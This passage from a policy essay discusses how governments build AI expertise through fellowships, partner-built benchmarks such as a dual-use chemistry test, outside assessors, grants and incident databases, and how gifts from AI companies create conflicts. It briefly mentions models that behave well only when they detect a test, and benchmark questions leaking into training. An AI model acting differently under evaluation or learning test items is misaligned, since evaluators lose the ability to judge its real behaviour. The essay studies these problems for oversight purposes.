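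The authority lacked the skill to audit a statistical model for discrimination, which would have mattered most during testing, before the model handled real applications. A data scientist with access to the model could have scored the same applications twice, changing only the nationality, and a lawyer could have explained what the difference meant. The same two people could have caught the problem later by comparing flagged applications with a random sample of the rest. Adding a human reviewer did not make up for the missing skill, because the reviewer could only guess when a score was wrong.

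### American technology teams since 2025

President Biden's 2023 order on AI set off a hiring drive that the government expected to bring in about 250 specialists by summer 2024 and 500 more by September 2025. When the Trump administration began cutting the workforce in early 2025, many of these hires were probably still on probation, which can last up to three years and makes staff easier to dismiss. Brookings could not determine how many of them left.

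The US Digital Service, whose engineers repaired agencies' public services, lost staff and became the US DOGE Service, named after the administration's cost-cutting drive. 18F, which built software for other agencies, no longer exists. One official from the cost-cutting drive conceded, "There's not enough tech talent here." Between January 2025 and April 2026, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise.

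The Tech Force is meant to fill part of the gap, but in November 2026 it was still well short of its first 1,000 engineers. An engineer on one of its short terms could build the benefits agency's prototype, but the contract with Tarn might run for five years, longer than the engineer would stay. Brookings therefore wants permanent technologists alongside the temporary ones, with a career path that gives them a reason to stay. It also wants the government to explain how the Tech Force differs from its other short-term programmes and to deal with conflicts of interest.

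### Does using AI help a government police it?

Forethought argues in *The AI Adoption Gap* that governments should adopt AI steadily and soon. A government that barely uses AI will struggle to check what companies tell it, and may end up leaving them to regulate themselves. If it waits for a crisis, it will have to buy in a hurry, perhaps with fewer companies left to choose from.

Building tools teaches skills that a regulator needs. i.AI's engineers have learned to distrust demonstrations and to ask what a score is being compared with, as AISI's testers must. *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025) describes a trial in which people in the control group borrowed colleagues' laptops to use the tool, which spoils a comparison and is hard to foresee without having run a trial. But i.AI tests only what it has built and leaves frontier models to AISI. Testing how well Heron sorts letters reveals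 little about whether a frontier model can break into a hospital's computer systems. Officials who only use a finished product learn even less, and contractors gain most of the experience when they do most of the work.

The counterargument is that a government will hesitate to restrict a company it relies on. Redbox, i.AI's chatbot for officials, had 5,330 users at its peak. i.AI stopped developing it in 2025 because Microsoft and others had begun to include similar tools in software that departments already used. The decision saved effort, and Redbox's engineers took their knowledge to other projects, but it moved officials from a government product to a commercial one.

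Building in-house doesn't remove the dependence either. Extract runs on Google's Gemini, according to Google's *UK government harnesses Gemini to support faster planning decisions*. The housing ministry is also paying Google £8.2 million to pilot a second planning tool (MHCLG, *Coverage of AI planning tools announcement*, 2026). That tool aims to halve the time needed to process homeowners' applications, according to *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning*, which Larter and Thacker (2026) wrote for Google DeepMind. The government also tests Gemini models for danger, through AISI. The contract is too small to give Google much influence over ministers, but if every council came to rely on Gemini, restricting it after a bad test would also slow down house-building.

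Governments are sometimes willing to confront companies they buy from. In early 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute that was partly about surveillance and autonomous weapons. But an agency that depends on a single supplier can lose it because of a dispute between that supplier and another department.

The case for adoption is therefore stronger when a government builds and tests its own tools than when it mainly buys subscriptions. How hard it is to switch models matters more than how much AI the government uses. The benefits agency can rerun its 1,000 letters on a competitor's model in a day, provided it owns the letters and the software around the model. It should also practise sorting the post for a week without Heron. If it can't cope without Heron, its own officials will be among the first to object when the government's testers recommend taking Heron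 off the market.

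## How researchers and think tanks can help

A university biologist who wants to help the Heron team could join it for a year, write test questions for it, check its results, or apply for a grant to invent a better test. A think tank could draft the form on which Tarn reports incidents. Even free help tends to go to waste unless the government prepares for it, for example by providing a desk and a security pass for the biologist, or an official with the authority to adopt the form.

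### Borrowing people

In the United States, the usual legal route for borrowing someone from a university or non-profit is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The agency, the lender and the person sign a written agreement that sets out the work, the dates and who pays what. A federal agency must first certify that a non-profit qualifies, and the person must have worked there for at least 90 days. A loan can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it by two more. The person can stay on the lender's payroll but has to follow federal ethics rules.

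Suppose a university pays a security researcher $250,000 a year, more than NIST is allowed to pay its own scientists. NIST could borrow the researcher for a year and reimburse the university $150,000, less than half of what IFP estimates a technical employee at the American centre costs. The researcher would keep the university salary and post.

An agency may not know any security researchers to borrow. Fellowship programmes find such people, train them and often pay them. The Horizon Fellowship places specialists in AI and biotechnology in federal agencies, Congress and think tanks. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reprints the fellowship's call for 2027. Applicants answer written questions, attend interviews and do a short paid work test. Successful applicants train part-time from January to March, learning how the government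 works and how to write a memo. They approach possible hosts in April and May and usually start in the summer. Horizon pays a mid-career fellow $130,000 a year, plus $20,000 for benefits and professional development, and the host directs the work.

Applications closed on 30 August 2026, and fellows start about a year after they apply. An office that needs someone sooner can try Horizon's rapid-response fellowship, which places experienced people in the executive branch as soon as possible.

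In Britain, the research organisation GovAI lends some of its staff to government. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) mentions part-time and full-time secondments to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and to the OECD, an international body of mostly rich democracies. GovAI also runs three-month research fellowships in London and Washington.

Horizon and GovAI both report good results, but they count different things. Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time jobs in policy and government. GovAI reports that about 60% of its alumni are in a longer-term AI governance job a year after their fellowship. Most of the others are studying, in temporary jobs or working in another field. Some of the 2025 fellows went to Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so the 60% isn't the share who joined a government.

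Neither figure shows how many of these people would have gone into policy anyway. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025 and took about 80 fellows, and people chosen from a pool that competitive can usually find work. In *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, Founders Pledge judged it too early to evaluate the fellowship's effect on careers with confidence. But all the fellows interviewed for the assessment felt that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service.

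Career figures also don't show what the host office gained. An office that is given a chemist at no charge, but hasn't planned for one, will probably have the chemist write briefings. Before accepting a fellow, the Heron team should decide what the fellow will produce, start any security clearance, and choose a permanent colleague to take over the work. The team might also ask for a fellow who specialises in programme management or operations. GovAI sees growing demand for people in these roles and opened a trial fellowship track for them in 2026.

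### DualChem, a test built with a company

A government sometimes needs a new test more than it needs extra testing staff. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes how Scale AI, a company that builds data sets and evaluations, developed a chemistry test called DualChem with the American centre.

The two sides worked under a cooperative research and development agreement, a type of contract Congress created for federal laboratories in the 1980s. The partners agree on a work plan and on who will own any inventions. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but can't pay the company. The company may also contribute money. This makes such agreements cheap for the government, but a company that works unpaid usually hopes for something else in return. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company could easily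 build more tests in any field the government cares about.

Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Experts then compiled 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them. The questions are deliberately ambiguous. A synthesis method might produce a useful material or a harmful one, so a model should not refuse every question.

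Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. They typically got about half the questions right, and the best scored about 67%. With 600 questions, the margin of error on that score is about four percentage points.

The results on refusals are more useful to a developer, because teaching a model to recognise dangerous questions achieves little if it doesn't change how the model responds. Models often recognised that a question was dual-use, meaning the answer could serve good or bad ends, and then answered it anyway. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

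Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead on the project, said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model. The accuracy scores measure only what the models know, so they are indirect evidence of uplift. A minister worried about amateurs making nerve agents would also need an uplift study.

Tests built with outsiders can also arrive late and become less useful as models improve. Scale and the centre announced their partnership in February 2025 and published DualChem some 20 months later, after the centre had been renamed twice. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, found that many tasks in existing biology tests no longer give useful information about models. The harder tasks still separated strong models from weak ones, and recent progress was concentrated in those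 tasks. Models can still improve on the top DualChem scores for now, but an agreement like this should include money for replacing questions that every new model gets right.

### A second assessor for secret tests

An outside body can also check the government's conclusions. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed that federally funded research centres do this for the classified hacking benchmark that the NSA controls under Executive Order 14409. Besides MIT Lincoln Laboratory, it suggested centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon University, all of which have worked on AI and cybersecurity.

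The model for this is FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services. An assessor examines the service, and officials then decide whether to authorise it. For Heron, a team at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute might run the classified tests and report the score. The proposal has one advantage over FedRAMP, which is that Tarn would not pay the centre, whereas a cloud company normally pays its own assessor.

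The extra step would take time, which matters when the government has the model for at most 30 days. The Federation accepts that it would also cost money but considers the cost manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. That argument is stronger for buildings than for staff, because an engineer who spends June testing Heron has to put off other work for the Defense Department, and few engineers anywhere have tested a frontier model. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new centre of this type for the Commerce Department, partly because such centres can compete with industry for recruits in a way that a government office can't.

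The Federation also counts the centres' existing relationships with the security agencies as an advantage. These relationships would help the work start quickly, but they might make an assessor reluctant to tell the NSA that its threshold is wrong. METR had the opposite problem because it relied on OpenAI for access. If the proposal goes ahead, an assessor who disagrees with the NSA should be able to report the disagreement to somebody outside the agency, such as the intelligence committees in Congress.

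### Grants for missing methods

Grants suit problems that nobody yet knows how to solve, such as telling whether a model behaves well only because it detects signs of a test. In 2025 AISI opened a £5 million Challenge Fund offering up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The fund's subjects include preventing misuse, protecting critical systems from failure and keeping autonomous systems under human oversight.

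If a researcher costs £100,000 a year in total, the largest grant pays for one person for two years. The most common disappointment with such grants is a good paper that no official can use, because the researcher has moved on, the code runs only on the university's computers, and the models in the study are no longer on sale. A funder can reduce this risk by asking for working code after six months instead of a paper after 24. For AISI, the obvious condition is that any new test must run in Inspect, its own free software, so that staff can try it on the next model the same week. But this condition would be wrong for theoretical work, which may have no code to deliver and may still turn out to matter more.

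### From a recommendation to a working draft

Think tanks mostly give governments reports. For example, two of them might respond to the attack on Hugging Face by calling for a national database of AI incidents.

| | Report that recommends a database | Report that an official can use |
|---|---|---|
| Data fields | "Relevant details of each incident" | 14 fields, each with a definition and a borderline example |
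| Prototype | None | A web form and a small database of 60 past incidents |
| Cost | "Adequate resources" | About $320,000 a year for 1,200 reports |
| Trial | "The government should run a pilot" | Two officials classified all 60 incidents, with the results attached |
| Legal basis | "Congress should act" | Draft wording, and a list of what an agency can do without a new law |

The fields in an incident database determine what anyone can learn from it later. If the form records only the date of an incident, nobody can calculate how long developers take to notice one. It should record when the incident began, who noticed it and when. It should also record the exact model version, whether the model was in a test or in public use, which systems it could reach, and where the logs are. GovAI's researchers have proposed a framework for analysing incidents that involve AI agents, which would be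 a sensible source of other fields.

The cost estimate has to include the calculations behind it. If each report takes 45 minutes to check and enter, 1,200 reports take 900 hours, or a little over half of an analyst's year. At $300,000 a year for a full-time employee, that time costs about $170,000, and a half-time engineer to maintain the software adds $150,000. An official who expects twice as many reports can then see that the analyst cost will double but the engineering cost probably won't.

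The trial is the part that think tanks are most likely to skip, and it often shows that the definitions need more work. Suppose the two officials agree on whether an incident is serious in 48 of the 60 cases, or 80%. Each of them called only 12 incidents serious, so two people guessing in those proportions would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

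(0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Of the 18 incidents that at least one official called serious, the officials agreed on only six. The definition of "serious" needs rewriting before anyone builds the full database.

A think tank can turn the weaker report into the stronger one in seven steps:

1. Find the official who would run the tool and ask what is stopping them from starting.
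2. Write out every field, with its definition and a case that only just qualifies.
3. Build a rough version that works on an ordinary government laptop.
4. Enter at least 50 past cases, including harmless ones, and have two officials classify them separately.
5. Estimate the cost of the first year and of a normal year after that, including maintenance.
6. Draft the form, guidance or legal text, and mark anything that requires a new law.
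7. Write down what result would show that the tool isn't working.

Researchers outside government have already done some of this work. GovAI's researchers helped write STREAM, a standard for what developers should disclose about tests of their models' chemical and biological capabilities. A regulator could adapt it into a reporting form. GovAI's policy director, Markus Anderljung, served as a vice-chair in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act.

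Another GovAI researcher, Luca Righetti, worked out how to convert a test result into an estimate of risk. Suppose AI lets an extra 10% of people with a science degree make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1%, with 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the 0.85-percentage-point increase implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the work and produced similar central estimates, though with high uncertainty. The exact number is too uncertain for a minister to rely on, but an official who disagrees with an assumption can replace it and see how much the estimate changes, which isn't possible with a report that only calls the risk "significant".

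### Funders with agendas

An official who adopts a finished draft also adopts the writer's choices, such as which incidents count as serious, so it is reasonable to ask who paid the writer.

Horizon received $30.1 million from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024, according to the tax filings summarised in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Good Ventures gave the most, $11.8 million. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that Open Philanthropy, Horizon's initial funder, was also an early backer of OpenAI. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, also helps fund GovAI.

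Horizon planned to place 35 fellows in 2026, according to the job site Misujob. At $150,000 each, they would cost more than $5 million a year, about half of what Congress gives the American testing centre, although some of the fellows go to think tanks rather than government.

Such funding came under renewed criticism in September 2026. Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn about AI. The Trump administration had meanwhile attacked the effective altruism movement for promoting "doom". Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and have long worried about AI catastrophes. Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that critics of the administration called the attack a distraction from the public's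 growing concern about AI.

The more serious worry is that a programme may mostly pick fellows who already share its funders' view of which risks matter, so the funders could influence advice without telling anyone what to think. An office with five fellows from one such programme could hear a lot about pandemics and very little about welfare systems that wrongly accuse people of fraud.

Defenders of these fellowships say that the host office chooses its fellows and directs their work, and that Horizon has several donors. Without such programmes, some congressional offices would have nobody who understands AI and would have to rely even more on company lobbyists. That seems reason enough for offices to keep accepting fellows, provided they publish who pays them and take some fellows from other sources.

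How much the source of funding matters also depends on whether a fellow tests or advises. If a fellow reports that Heron broke into 22 networks, a colleague with a different funder can repeat the test. No such test exists for a judgement that pandemics deserve more of the minister's attention than fraud, so an office needs a wider range of funders for its advisers than for its testers.

GovAI has a different possible conflict, because it advises developers on their safety frameworks and governments on how to regulate them. It lists philanthropic funders and individual donors, so the risk of a company buying its opinion is smaller than the risk of its researchers becoming attached to rules they helped design. But researchers who have seen how a company applies its framework will probably write better rules than people who have only read one. They can help write the rules, but someone else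 should judge whether a framework they advised on complies.

### Companies that help to build the tests

A company that knows a test's questions in advance could train its model to answer them. Scale is not one of the main developers, but Meta, which develops large AI models, bought 49% of it in June 2025, four months after Scale announced the agreement with the American centre. People also move between testers and developers. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, a researcher who worked at Scale on a study of how much AI helps novices with biology has been at OpenAI since June 2026. Such moves are normal in a small field, but people who make them can take knowledge of a test to the company that has to pass it.

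Fenkell answers that the questions are kept private so that models can't have been trained on them, and that the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions. Few others seem able to do the work, since the people who can write 600 good questions about dual-use chemistry and run 30 models on them mostly work for companies or have worked for one.

The government can check for leaks cheaply. Its own chemists could write another 100 questions that Scale never sees. If most models score about two points lower on these, the new questions are probably slightly harder. A model that scores 15 points lower may have learned the original questions, since the margin of error on 100 questions is only about 10 points. The centre should also publish its partner's owners and customers with the results. That isn't guaranteed, since NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did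 not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### £200 million in model credits

Britain has accepted a much larger gift from the companies whose models it tests. In October 2026 the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The government will contribute £100 million. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, according to the government's description in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Both companies will also give the lab "trusted access" to their models, and Google DeepMind will help with research.

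The credits could therefore make up two-thirds of the lab's starting resources. Unlike cash, they are for use on the donors' own models, as WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) reports. They probably cost the donors less than their face value. If providing £1 worth of use costs a company 40p (an invented figure), £200 million in credits would cost the two companies £80 million.

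The lab's scientists will build their tools around the free models, and switching later would be expensive. By then a minister thinking of restricting Claude would have to consider the effect on Britain's defences against disease. The timing is also awkward, because the same package included an extra £120 million for AISI, which tests both donors' models, Eastern Eye reports. The links are also personal. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, reports that the lab was praised by Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's former AI adviser, who now leads international affairs at Anthropic. Reid describes Britain as trying to be an "honest broker" on AI, which is harder for a government that takes gifts from the companies.

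The lab still has good reasons to accept the credits. It needs frontier models, and without the gift it would have to buy them with public money. It also needs the companies' permission, because the filters that stop a terrorist from asking about a virus can also stop a vaccine researcher. The donors are competitors, so the lab won't depend on only one of them. The lab will be an independent non-profit, and AISI, not the lab, decides how to test models before release.

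However, the separation may not be complete. According to Hindustan Times, one of the lab's two aims is to make sure AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. If the lab's scientists found that a donor's model does help, they would have to report a company that supplies much of what they work with.

The government should take the credits and publish the agreements, which should state that a donor can't withdraw credits or access because of anything the lab or AISI finds. The lab should spend part of its cash on other models, including open-weight ones that it can run itself, and check once a year that its most important tools still work on them. Ministers haven't yet announced who will sit on the lab's scientific advisory committee. Members who work for a donor or own shares in it should have no say in research on that donor's models.
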